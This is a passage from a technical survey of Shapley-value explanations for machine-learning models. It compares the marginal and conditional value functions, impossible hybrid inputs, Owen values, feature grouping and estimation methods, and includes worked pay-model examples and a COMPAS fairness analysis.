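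*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses the graph without excluding any coalition. It evaluates a sample of coalitions and uses their worths to fit a compact approximation of the worths of all coalitions. The approximation has one small array of numbers per node, joined along the graph's links, and the algorithm computes the Shapley values from it exactly. On small molecules, the results closely matched those from evaluating every coalition. Distant nodes can still interact, but only through the links between them. Testing the approximation on coalitions not used in the fitting measures how well this assumption holds.

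The approximation worked well for networks that pass information between neighbours, usually explaining more than 90 percent of the variation in worths. For a graph transformer, in which every node can influence every other directly, it explained only 52 percent across six molecules. Myerson's additivity is a stricter assumption, so it is particularly risky for such models.

Heidari and Rabusseau leave the choice between Shapley and Myerson values to the user. They computed Myerson values, but could compare them with exact ones for only three molecules, of 8, 13 and 14 atoms. The average cosine similarity was 0.965, where 1 means that two lists of attributions are proportional. For the largest molecule, their method took 0.8 seconds and the exact computation took 169.

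#### Leaving coalitions out without replacing them

Some methods skip coalitions to save time and don't substitute any value for them. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies a window that slides over the parts of a language model's prompt. The algorithm tries every subset of the parts inside the window and keeps everything outside it in the prompt. It computes Shapley values for each window, then averages each part's values across windows. C-Shapley keeps unbroken runs of present words, whereas this method considers only coalitions whose absent words all fit inside one window.

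Naudot and colleagues prove that the method violates both efficiency and symmetry, although null players still get 0. Their example has four parts, a, b, c and d, and a window of two. The coalitions {a, b} and {b, c} are worth 1, all four parts together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. Parts a and c are interchangeable, but their algorithm gives 1 to a, 1 to b, 3/4 to c and 1/2 to d, for a total of 3.25 rather than 2. The printed proof leaves out the parts outside the window and gets 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which violate the same axioms. Part a appears in one window and c in two, so their position in the prompt affects their credit. Myerson's rule avoids this failure of efficiency because it gives every coalition a worth before dividing anything.

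### Merging features into one player

If nobody wants a separate attribution for the "green" column, the analyst can treat the whole colour category as one player. The only nonempty coalitions are then size, colour and both, so Shapley's theorem applies in full. The one-hot contradiction disappears because the colour columns receive a single joint share.

Merging features can give a different result from adding up their attributions afterwards. In the three-player game from Airiau's slides, players 2 and 3 together get 75 and player 1 gets 45. If players 2 and 3 become one player with a worth of 70, that player gets 95 and player 1 gets 25. The choice of groups therefore affects features outside them, and the axioms apply only after someone has made that choice.

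In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a value that keeps the groups but divides credit inside them. The groups enter in random order, and the members of each group enter one after another, also in random order. With two pairs of variables, this allows the same eight orders as Huettner and Sunder's restriction. Each group's total equals what it would get as a single player, so that total depends only on the worths of coalitions made up of whole groups. Dividing the total inside a group still requires the worths of coalitions that contain only part of that group.

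The large green item shows the difference. Its attributions depend on what the coded model returns for an impossible item marked both red and green:

| Method (shares for size, "red", "green") | Model returns 0 | Model returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Owen value | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Dubey's facilities | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
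| Colour as one player | 1/2, and 1/2 for colour | 1/2, and 1/2 for colour |

With the Owen value, the impossible input does not affect the attribution to size, but it still affects how credit is split between the colour columns. An analyst who considers that split meaningless can report only the columns' total, as merging does.

Merging works less well when the excluded coalitions are not exactly those that split a group. On the path, merging features 1 and 2 into one player removes {1, 3}, but it also removes the admissible coalitions {1}, {2} and {2, 3}. Merging features 2 and 3 would also remove {1, 3}, and nothing in the family determines which pair to merge. With the pregnancy features, a merged player would show how much pregnancy mattered overall, but not how much the week added to the fact of being pregnant. A precedence constraint can separate the two effects.

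### Groups found from the model

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use an algorithm to group features that interact, meaning that their joint effect on the worth differs from the sum of their separate effects. In one of their examples, the model is X₁ + 2X₂X₃, the explained input is (1, 1, 1), and the features are independent with mean 0. The ordinary Shapley value gives each feature 1, which Sivill and Flach find misleading because changing X₂ or X₃ alone has twice the effect of changing X₁. Their method gives 1 to X₁ and 2 to the group containing X₂ and X₃.

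When no interaction crosses a group boundary, each group contributes the same amount whichever other groups are present, so its Shapley value is its own worth above the baseline. For the same reason, the group's attribution equals the sum of its members' ordinary Shapley values (here, 1 + 1 = 2). Shapley Sets reports this total without dividing it among the members.

The groups can become too large to be useful. If feature 1 interacts with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, all three go in one group, even if features 1 and 3 never interact directly. For the large green item, size interacts with colour, so the two form a single group with the entire attribution of 1, which is correct but only repeats the prediction.

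The algorithm groups features that interact in the model, and these may differ from features that are related in meaning. Suppose a model adds 1 for a large item and 1 if the "green" column contains a 1. With a fixed baseline, the "red" and "green" columns do not interact in this model, so the algorithm would leave them separate. Someone who objects to splitting a category would still have to group its columns by hand. The search can also involve impossible inputs, because with a baseline the algorithm tests for interactions by combining values from two randomly chosen inputs.

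A joint attribution can also hide which feature the model uses. Sivill and Flach consider the model X₁ + X₃ when X₂ always equals X₃. With the conditional value function, X₂ and X₃ carry the same information, so the algorithm merges them and reports one number for both. This avoids giving X₂ separate credit, but a reader cannot tell that changing X₂ alone would not affect the model's output.

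## The marginal value function and impossible inputs

Myerson's and Dubey's rules complete a game by deriving the missing worths from those of the admissible coalitions. The marginal value function doesn't need this step, because every worth is computed by running the model, even on inputs that match no real person. Formally, no coalition is excluded, so the dispute is about whether these numbers should count as worths.

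### Running the model on hybrid inputs

The analyst computes v(S) from a set of real inputs, called the background data. In every row, the analyst replaces the features in S with their values from x, the input being explained, and then averages the model's outputs over the modified rows.

Suppose a model predicts hourly pay from age and years of work experience. It returns $30 for anyone with at least 15 years of experience. For everyone else it returns $20 from the age of 30 and $12 below that. The explained input is a 20-year-old with one year of experience, so the prediction is $12. With four workers as background data, the outputs are:

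| Background worker | Neither feature present | Only age present | Only experience present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25, 3 years | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Age 35, 5 years | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Age 45, 20 years | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Age 60, 38 years | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Average (the worth) | 23 | 21 | 18 |

When both features are present, every row becomes the explained input and the worth is 12. The attributions are

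age: ½(21 − 23) + ½(12 − 18) = −4

experience: ½(18 − 23) + ½(12 − 21) = −7

and they add up to −11, the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. To find the worth of age alone, the analyst had to ask the model about a 20-year-old with 38 years of experience.

Chen and colleagues point out that an analyst can also average last, after computing Shapley values separately with each background row as a fixed baseline. Compared with the 45-year-old alone, for example, age gets −4 and experience −14. The analyst is therefore comparing the prediction with the background data, and can choose those data to suit the question. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) suggest that a lender explaining a refusal use a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature the applicant cannot change. Those features then get no attribution, so the explanation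 covers only what the applicant could change.

Each hybrid takes all its absent features from the same row, which preserves any dependence among them. Some methods instead draw each absent feature from a different row, which produces more unrealistic combinations. This can also change the sum of the attributions. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two binary features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the model multiplies them. The average prediction is 1/2, but drawing the features separately gives 1/4, so the attributions for the same prediction sum to 1/4 more.

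This calculation takes many model runs but very little statistical work. With ten features and 100 background rows, an exact answer requires 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 runs. There is no need to estimate how the features depend on each other, and the average over a random sample of rows is an unbiased estimate of the true worth.

### The case for setting inputs freely

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, although Lundberg and Lee offered it only as a practical substitute for the conditional expectation. It also argues that trying to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional expectation more closely is a mistake.

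Their argument separates the true features of a person from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. In ordinary use the two coincide. But the numbers alone cause the output, and an analyst can change one of them without changing the others. Typing 20 into the age field leaves the experience field as it was, even though age and experience go together in real workers. To find out what an input does to the output, the analyst should therefore set it and let the remaining inputs vary as they naturally do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(…) means setting a quantity rather than observing it, and Y is the model's output,

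E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) ].

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Conditioning on x_S instead would change the distribution of the other inputs and so mix their influence with that of the features in S. The equation holds regardless of real-world causal relationships, which is an advantage over Asymmetric Shapley Values, which require someone to supply a causal order.

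The main practical benefit of the marginal value function is that a feature the model ignores always gets zero, which the conditional value function does not guarantee. Janzing and colleagues consider two binary features that always agree, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the worths are 1/2 for the empty coalition, 1 for {1}, 1/2 for {2} and 1 for both, so feature 1 gets 1/2 and feature 2 gets 0.

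To get the worth of {2}, the analyst runs the model on (0, 1), which cannot occur. This impossible input is informative because, if two features never differ in the data, the analyst must make them differ to learn from the model's outputs which one it uses. An engineer looking for a bug needs to know which feature the model uses. So does a rejected loan applicant, who would gain nothing by changing a feature that has no effect on the prediction.

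Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from axioms. They object that the usual uniqueness theorem concerns the game v, while users care about the model f, so they restate the axioms for models. In their null player axiom, a feature gets zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. They checked this on data from 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that predicted disease progression from only three of the ten available features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement). Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave zero to the other seven.

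With continuous features, the restated axioms still allow infinitely many methods, so Sundararajan and Najmi add two more axioms. Changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not affect the attributions. If raising a feature never lowers the output, a higher value of that feature must not get a lower attribution. Under some technical conditions, only the Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfies all the axioms.

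This theorem singles out the fixed baseline rather than the marginal value function, which averages over many baselines. Most of the axioms still hold after averaging, but symmetry can fail. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, each feature is either 1 or 2, and the explained input is (2, 2). If 90 percent of people have a 2 for the first feature and 10 percent have a 2 for the second, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model is symmetric in the two features. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation. Janzing and colleagues reply that the unusual value accounts for more of the gap between the model's output and its average, which seems right if the aim is to explain that gap.

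The theorem also assumes the point a sceptic would dispute, that a feature counts as ignored only if it has no effect for any combination of the other features, even an impossible one. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that fixed baselines can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a photograph with some pixels replaced by black ones, but they don't restrict the axioms to realistic inputs.

The numerical evidence for the marginal value function is weaker than the causal argument. Janzing and colleagues compared the marginal and conditional value functions on linear models, taking the correct attribution of feature j to be its coefficient times (xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). They ran 1,000 trials each with simulated features and smartphone motion data, and the marginal version had smaller errors. But for a linear model, the exact marginal attribution always equals this formula, so its only errors came from sampling.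 The trials therefore show how far the conditional attributions are from the marginal ones, and the choice between them still rests on the causal argument.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, tested whether features the model ignores get zero importance when the importances must be estimated. The model was 2x₁ + x₃, and an unused feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. With marginal worths and 500 observations per trial, the method wrongly identified x₂ as important in 5 percent of 60 trials, about the rate expected by chance.

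### Two models that agree on all possible data

The toy dataset from Mase and colleagues shows what the freedom to set inputs costs. It has three binary features and seven equally likely inputs, because (1, 1, 0) cannot occur. One of their models is

f(x) = x₁ · x₂ · (1 − x₃),

which returns 1 for (1, 1, 0) and 0 for everything else. On every input that can occur, it is therefore indistinguishable from a model that always returns 0.

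Mase and colleagues use the table to illustrate their own method, which gives all three features zero. We can work out the marginal attributions for the explained input (0, 0, 0) from the same table. If feature 1 or feature 2 is present, its value of 0 makes the product 0. With no features present, the inputs are the seven real rows and the worth is again 0. For the remaining coalition, {3}, the third value is 0 and the first two come from a background row. The row (1, 1, 1) produces the hybrid (1, 1, 0), which is the only one of the seven inputs with an output of 1, so v({3}) = 1/7.

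Feature 3 adds 1/7 when it enters first, which has a weight of 1/3. Features 1 and 2 each remove 1/7 when they enter directly after feature 3, which has a weight of 1/6. The attributions are

φ₁ = φ₂ = (1/6)·(0 − 1/7) = −1/42 and φ₃ = (1/3)·(1/7 − 0) = 1/21.

The attributions add up to 0, as efficiency requires, because the prediction and the average prediction are both 0. The prediction is the same for everyone, yet the attributions imply that the third feature raised it and the other two lowered it. For the input (1, 1, 1), the attributions are larger, at 2/21, 2/21 and −4/21.

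This effect can be arbitrarily large. If the model returned 1,000 for (1, 1, 0), the attributions for (0, 0, 0) would be about −24, −24 and 48, but the model's accuracy on real data would not change. A model that always returns 0 has attributions of 0 for all three features, so two models that give the same outputs on all possible data can receive different explanations.

Few people would build a model to detect an input that cannot occur, but ordinary training can produce the same situation. Consider a second version of the pay model that checks age first. It returns $12 for everyone under 30, and for older workers $30 or $20 depending on whether they have 15 years of experience. If nobody starts work before the age of 16, nobody under 30 has 15 years of experience, and the two versions agree on every possible worker. They disagree about the 20-year-olds with 20 and 38 years of experience.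 The worth of age alone falls from 21 to 12, and the attributions change:

| | Age | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Model that checks experience first | −4 | −7 |
| Model that checks age first | −8.5 | −2.5 |

The main reason for the low prediction is now age instead of experience. Both versions of the model fit the data equally well, so a learning algorithm could have produced either. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020) make the general point that models are trained on few if any impossible inputs, so training does not keep their outputs on such inputs reasonable. Explanations that rest on impossible inputs can therefore misrepresent how a model behaves on real data.

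Someone who accepts the causal argument can answer that the two pay models are different functions, and that an explanation of the function should distinguish them. This answer has force because a method must distinguish such models if it is to give ignored features zero. Take again the two features that always agree, and compare the models f = x₁ and g = x₂, which are identical on all possible data. If a method gave both models the same explanation and also gave ignored features zero, feature 2 would get zero because f ignores it, and feature 1 would get zero because g ignores it. But the attributions for the input (1, 1) must add up to 1/2, so no method can meet all three requirements, however it assigns worths.

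A critic of the marginal value function therefore has to give up a requirement too, and which requirement matters most depends on who is asking. The engineer wants to know which columns the program reads, so f and g should get different explanations. A worker, however, wants to know why the predicted pay is so low. Both models predict the same pay for any given worker who could exist, so the difference between −4 and −8.5 for age does not reflect a difference in how they would treat this worker or any other.

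### How unrealistic the hybrids are

Mase and colleagues plotted hybrid points for two well-known datasets. In one, they shuffled the crime rates of Boston districts relative to the share of large residential lots. In the other, they shuffled people's hip measurements relative to their waist measurements. Many of the shuffled points lie well away from the real ones and don't match any part of Boston or any likely human body. The researchers consider predictions at such points unreliable at best and possibly meaningless. *shapr*'s developers likewise say that a model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance.

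The plots do not put a number on the problem, but a calculation gives some idea of how it grows with correlation. Suppose two features follow a bivariate normal distribution, and draw the region around the centre that contains 99 percent of real points. Then form hybrids by taking one feature from one random person and the other from another:

| Correlation between the features | Share of hybrids outside the region |
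|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | about 4% |
| 0.9 | about 35% |

These hybrids are improbable but possible, because a normal distribution gives every point a nonzero density. When real data has hard limits, such as the limit on how much experience someone can have at a given age, hybrids can be impossible.

The share of unrealistic hybrids is still a poor measure of how much they distort the attributions. For the input (0, 0, 0) in the toy dataset, combining eight coalitions with seven rows gives 56 model runs. Only one run uses the impossible input, but that run causes all three nonzero attributions. In Janzing and colleagues' example with two features that always agree, a quarter of the runs use impossible inputs, yet a defender of the marginal value function would call the result exactly right.

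Whether the model has interactions between features matters more. If its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the marginal attribution of a feature is the value of its function at x minus that function's average over the data. Every value in this calculation belongs to a real person, so the effects of impossible combinations cancel out. They do not cancel in the pay model, because the effect of age depends on experience. Impossible inputs are therefore most worrying when a model has strong interactions between features that are also strongly dependent in the data.

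### What software does by default

Many users never choose a value function and just use the default. Of the 24 algorithms that Chen and colleagues compare, eight use marginal worths, nine use conditional ones and five use a single baseline. The other two come from game theory and take the worths as given. The marginal group includes KernelSHAP, the method from Lundberg and Lee's original paper that works with any model.

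For models built from decision trees, the SHAP package includes a faster exact method called TreeSHAP, which has two settings. The interventional setting uses the marginal value function. The path-dependent setting needs no background data, because when a tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. Chen and colleagues describe the path-dependent setting as a rough estimate of the conditional value function.

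Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SHAP package had already changed its tree method in line with their argument. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reports that the interventional setting was the default whenever a user supplied background data. An older version of the SHAP documentation lists the same default, and lists the path-dependent setting as the default when there are no background data. The current documentation lists "auto" as the default. Gnasso describes recent releases as defaulting to the marginal value function, but calls the choice between the two value functions unsettled.

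Other packages differ. The tree method in shapiq, another Python package for Shapley values, is path-dependent unless the user asks for the interventional version, and *shapr* specialises in conditional worths. Two analysts who explain the same prediction with different packages may therefore get different attributions, even if neither chose a value function.

Switching TreeSHAP to the path-dependent setting avoids running the model on hybrid inputs, but the explanation still depends on more than possible data. If the four background workers were also the training examples for the two pay models, the path-dependent attributions for age and experience would be −3 and −8 for the model that checks experience first, and −8.5 and −2.5 for the one that checks age first. The models agree on every possible worker, but their explanations differ because the order of the splits affects the branch weights.

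## The conditional value function and credit for unused features

The two pay models predict the same wage for every worker who could exist, but the marginal value function gives them different explanations. The conditional value function gives them the same explanation because it averages predictions only over possible inputs that match the explained input on the present features.

To find the worth of age alone, the analyst averages the predictions for actual 20-year-olds. None of them has 15 years of experience, so the worth is $12 under either model. For experience alone, the average covers workers with one year of experience. Suppose a quarter of them are 30 or older. Both models predict $20 for these workers and $12 for the rest, which gives a worth of $14. If the average prediction is again $23, the attributions are

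age: ½(12 − 23) + ½(12 − 14) = −6.5

experience: ½(14 − 23) + ½(12 − 12) = −4.5

They add up to −11, as before, and they are the same for both models.

### A worth for every coalition

If x can occur and the features take finitely many values, the inputs that match x on the features in any coalition have positive probability, so their average prediction is well defined. Every coalition is then admissible, v(N) is the prediction for x, and the four axioms determine a unique division of the resulting game. The analyst doesn't have to restrict the order of arrival, invent worths or merge features.

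When features are continuous, the event X_S = x_S usually has probability 0, and the average prediction given that event is defined only up to changes on a set of probability 0. We therefore need an extra assumption to make the worth at x a definite number, for example that the average prediction varies continuously with x_S.

The conditional value function answers only the objection to impossible inputs. An analyst who thinks the "green" column means nothing without the "red" one will still object to giving "green" a worth on its own, even if that worth is an average over green items. Amoukou and colleagues found that attributions changed with how a category was coded, even though they used conditional worths.

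In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues call the resulting attributions on-manifold Shapley values. They imagine that a few hidden quantities generate all the features, so the possible inputs form a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all feature combinations. Hybrid inputs usually lie off this surface. Any two models that agree on the surface get the same on-manifold attributions.

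### Two equal coins

The drawback of this guarantee is that a feature can get credit even if the model never uses it. Suppose the two binary features that always agree are fair coin flips, and the explained input is again (1, 1). The average prediction is 1/2 whichever coin the model uses.

| Model | Marginal worths of {1} and {2} | Marginal attributions | Conditional worths of {1} and {2} | Conditional attributions |
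|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 and 1/2 | (1/2, 0) | 1 and 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| f = x₂ | 1/2 and 1 | (0, 1/2) | 1 and 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

For the model f = x₁, the conditional worth of {2} is 1, because the first coin always shows 1 when the second does. Changing the model to f = x₂ swaps the marginal attributions but leaves the conditional ones unchanged.

This does not violate the null player axiom. Feature 2 is not a null player because adding it to the empty coalition raises the conditional worth from 1/2 to 1. Symmetry requires the two coins to get equal shares. But an analyst cannot infer that a feature is a null player because the model ignores it, or that the model ignores a feature because it is a null player. For example, a model that returns x₁ − x₂ uses both coins but outputs 0 on every possible input, so both are null players in the conditional game. The marginal attributions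 for that model are 1/2 and −1/2.

Ordinary correlation has a similar effect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers the linear model f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. For normally distributed features, the conditional attributions are

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

If β₁ = 0, the model does not use feature 1, but feature 1 still gets a Shapley value of ρβ₂x₁/2. Take ρ = 0.8, β₂ = 1 and the input (2, 0). The prediction equals the average, yet feature 1 gets 0.8 and feature 2 gets −0.8. Learning that x₁ = 2 raises the expected prediction by 1.6, and then learning that x₂ = 0 returns it to the average.

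The conditional value function still credits unused features when an analyst averages over a whole dataset. In Gnasso's test, the model does not use feature x₂, which is correlated with x₁. The marginal importances of x₁ and x₂ are 4 and 0, while the conditional ones are 2.72 and 1.28.

### Defect or merit

Credit for a feature the model does not use is a defect for someone who wants to change a prediction. Mase and colleagues accept this, but they still want a method to be able to give such credit.

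An auditor may need to credit features the model does not use. A lender that removes race from its model can still exploit features associated with race, a practice known as redlining. If unused features always get zero credit, an audit will find that race has no influence. Mase and colleagues therefore consider it essential that a method used in fairness studies can credit a variable the model does not contain.

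Frye and colleagues showed how a developer could take advantage of the automatic zero. If a person's other features determine their sex, the developer can replace the sex input with a formula that calculates sex from those features. The new model makes the same prediction for every possible person but never reads the sex column, so the marginal attribution of sex drops to zero.

They tried a version of this on the census income data. After training a neural network, they trained it further with a penalty on any change in its output when only sex was switched. The altered network was as accurate as the original, at 85 percent, and made the same prediction for over 98.5 percent of the data. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional importances of the features stayed similar.

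An auditor would want to know that the penalty had barely changed the predictions. But conditional credit is weak evidence of discrimination, because the conditional value function would also assign credit to sex in a model that used only working hours, if men and women worked different hours.

The credit can also be misleadingly small. Mase and colleagues note that closely related variables share their importance, which can make a protected variable look less important than it is. If there are k identical coins, each gets credit of 1/(2k). Anyone who chooses the list of features can therefore shrink a protected feature's attribution by adding near copies of it.

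Conditional attributions are easier to interpret when the aim is to learn about the data. If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, the conditional worth of S is the probability of that outcome given x_S. Frye and colleagues tested this connection with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no survey answers about other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. These gains agreed with the conditional importances of the original forest. TreeSHAP's path-dependent setting gave results closer to the marginal importances, so it is a poor substitute for the conditional value function.

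In another test, Frye and colleagues built data for which they knew the right explanation. Each of 20 features was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1 percent of cases, the outliers, the first five readings were centred on the opposite value. A model learned to identify the outliers perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest attributions. With marginal worths, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional worths produced far fewer errors.

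The marginal value function failed because it mixed readings from cases with different hidden values, creating new outliers that the model flagged even when the present features were all normal. This is good evidence against using the marginal value function to explain anomalies, since a case is anomalous here only because of its combination of feature values.

A better-founded value function may not help the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, reports that the conditional version made analysts significantly more confident but not more accurate.

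### Rozenfeld's causal objection

Rozenfeld argues that nobody should use the conditional value function when features are correlated. The analysis builds on Janzing and colleagues' distinction between real-world quantities and the model's inputs.

Rozenfeld's argument considers both possible causal directions between two features. In each case, the feature that influences the other should enter first, as in Asymmetric Shapley Values. With conditional worths, the average of the two results is exactly the conditional Shapley value. For the coins and f = x₁, the attributions are (1/2, 0) if feature 1 enters first and (0, 1/2) if feature 2 does, which average to (1/4, 1/4). Rozenfeld concludes that using the conditional value function means treating each correlation as a causal effect in both directions, which confuses correlation with causation. The objection does not apply to methods that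 use conditional worths but take the order from a known causal structure.

The calculation is right, but the Shapley value averages over both orders in every two-player game, whatever the worths mean. An analyst can use the average without believing either causal account. The worth v({2}) = 1 can mean that someone who sees only the second coin should expect an output of 1, which is true and is not a claim about causes. Rozenfeld would reply that explanation is ultimately about causality, since its purpose is to find out how the model produced a prediction. The objection is therefore decisive against reading conditional attributions as the effects of changing inputs. It is weaker against someone who wants to know what they can learn about the prediction from each feature.

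Rozenfeld regards the problems of the marginal value function as practical ones, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation. Rozenfeld expects analysts can at least partly remedy them, even for impossible combinations such as a driving licence held by someone under 16. More data would improve a model's predictions for rare combinations, but no data could show what it should predict for an impossible one.

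### Estimating the worths

The conditional value function is also difficult to use in practice, because every coalition other than the empty and full ones needs its own conditional distribution. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 2 such coalitions, or 16,382 for 14 features. The marginal value function needs just as many worths, but they can all be calculated from one set of background rows.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed four ways to estimate these distributions. The simplest assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives a formula for every conditional distribution. A more flexible version, the Gaussian copula, lets each feature have any distribution but assumes that the features depend on each other as jointly normal variables would.

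The empirical method makes neither assumption. It gives each training row a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²), where D measures how far the row is from x on the features in S. With a small σ, the estimate depends on a few close matches and varies a lot from sample to sample. Increasing σ gives more weight to rows that match badly, and the estimate approaches the marginal worth. The method worked well only when S contained a few features, so the fourth approach uses it for coalitions of up to three features and uses the normal distribution or the copula for larger ones.

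Aas and colleagues tested the methods in simulations where they could calculate the exact conditional attributions. For a linear model with three normally distributed features and a correlation above 0.05, every method they tried came closer to the exact values than the marginal calculation did. This shows that marginal attributions are poor estimates of conditional ones, but it doesn't show that conditional attributions are the right target.

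These estimates can also produce impossible inputs. The empirical method takes the absent features from a similar row but keeps the present ones from x, so it still runs the model on hybrid inputs. A fitted normal distribution can fill in a negative number of years of experience. Only the exact conditional distribution is certain to exclude such inputs.

Frye and colleagues developed two methods based on neural networks. One learns to generate the absent features from the present ones. The other trains a second network to predict the model's output directly from the present features. This works because, of all predictions based on x_S, the conditional average has the smallest mean squared error. The second network learns from the model's outputs on real rows, so nobody has to fill in anything. They compared how well each method's worths predicted the model's output:

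| Mean squared error | Marginal worths | Generated features | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Abalone (shellfish) age | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Census income | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

The error cannot reach zero because the present features do not fully determine the output. For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could calculate the best possible score, which was also about 0.044. Direct prediction needed roughly a tenth as many model runs as generating features did, but it requires an analyst to train a new network for each model, while a network that generates features can serve every model trained on the same data.

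More recent work has reduced the training time. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN can make predictions from a new table without further training, so they could apply it to each coalition separately. On abalone data with eight features, its error was about 3 percent lower than that of the best earlier method, and it took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, although it ran on faster hardware. For 162 people in a census dataset with 14 features, it took three days. A tree-based method was slightly more accurate but took 35 days.

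Coalitions that few rows match are still a problem. A regression can estimate the worth of a coalition that only one row matches, but only by extrapolating from other rows. These coalitions matter because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, and the largest coalitions match the fewest rows.

Olsen and Christensen ran into a related limit when they used TabPFN to estimate all the coalitions at once from at most 50,000 rows. This left about 197 rows per coalition with eight features, but three with 14. The results were generally worse than those from separate models. Their error measure averages over all coalitions and test inputs, so a method can score well and still give bad attributions for an unusual person.

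#### Confidence intervals

Gnasso developed confidence intervals for conditional worths, but they cover a feature's importance across a dataset rather than its attribution in a single prediction. For this measure of importance, the worth of a feature subset S is the negative of the average squared difference between the prediction and its conditional average given the features in S. A feature is therefore important if knowing it brings that conditional average closer to the prediction.

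The method uses one part of the data to estimate how the features depend on each other, and the rest to estimate their importance. For each coalition, it fills in the absent features in two independent batches and multiplies the gap from one batch by the gap from the other. Squaring the gap from a single batch would also square that batch's random error and overstate the result.

A 95 percent interval should contain the true importance in 95 percent of repeated samples. In simulations with five independent features and 500 observations, Gnasso's intervals did so in 91 to 96 percent of samples. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, the rates for those two fell to 73 and 68 percent, and larger samples did not solve the problem. In another simulation, where the method assumed the wrong form of dependence, the rates were 80 and 88 percent.

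When features have correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso suggests reporting one importance for the whole group or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data. The intervals are therefore least reliable for strongly dependent features, where the choice between marginal and conditional worths can matter most.

### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues' Cohort Shapley, which they used in their study of criminal defendants, does not require fitting a distribution or training a second model. Each worth is the average prediction for a cohort of observed subjects who are similar to the explained subject on the present features. Categorical values usually count as similar only if they are equal, while the user can treat numerical values as similar if they lie within a chosen distance or fall in the same range. The method averages only predictions for real rows, so the user needs a list of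 predictions but not the model itself.

Mase and colleagues' toy dataset shows how an unused feature gets credit. The model is x₁ − 2x₂, which does not use feature 3, and the explained input is (0, 0, 0). If all eight inputs are equally likely, the attributions are −1/2, 1 and 0. Ruling out (1, 1, 0) changes them to about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. Learning that x₃ = 0 now means that x₁ and x₂ cannot both be 1, which raises the average prediction from −3/7 to −1/3. Feature 3 gets a third of this increase, or 2/63.

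The user has to decide what counts as similar for each feature. Wide ranges include people who have little in common with the subject being explained, while narrow ones leave few matches. Mase and colleagues accept this requirement because people can inspect and debate each choice, which is harder to do with a neural network that generates data.

The study of defendants used predictions from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its formula is proprietary and does not use race. The defendants were Black or White and came from Broward County, Florida. The prediction is 1 if the tool placed a defendant in the upper six of its ten risk levels and 0 otherwise. Many defendants match on all five features, so the attributions explain the average prediction for a defendant's closest matches, which may differ from the defendant's own prediction.

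Because the method needs only one number per defendant, Mase and colleagues could also apply it to whether the person was arrested again within two years. By additivity, the attributions for the difference between outcome and prediction are the differences between the two sets of attributions. Their 2021 analysis gives these averages for race:

| Average attribution to race | Black defendants | White defendants |
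|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| Actual reoffending | +0.032 | −0.048 |
| Actual minus predicted | −0.035 | +0.054 |

Race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White one. Just under half of the average effect corresponds to a difference in recorded reoffending. The rest suggests that the tool overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for White ones. Mase and colleagues measured the uncertainty by repeatedly reweighting the data at random, and found that both averages in the last row differed significantly from zero.

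Gender shows the opposite pattern. For women, it lowered the prediction by an average of only 0.002 but lowered actual reoffending by 0.085. The tool's predictions barely reflected women's lower rate of reoffending.

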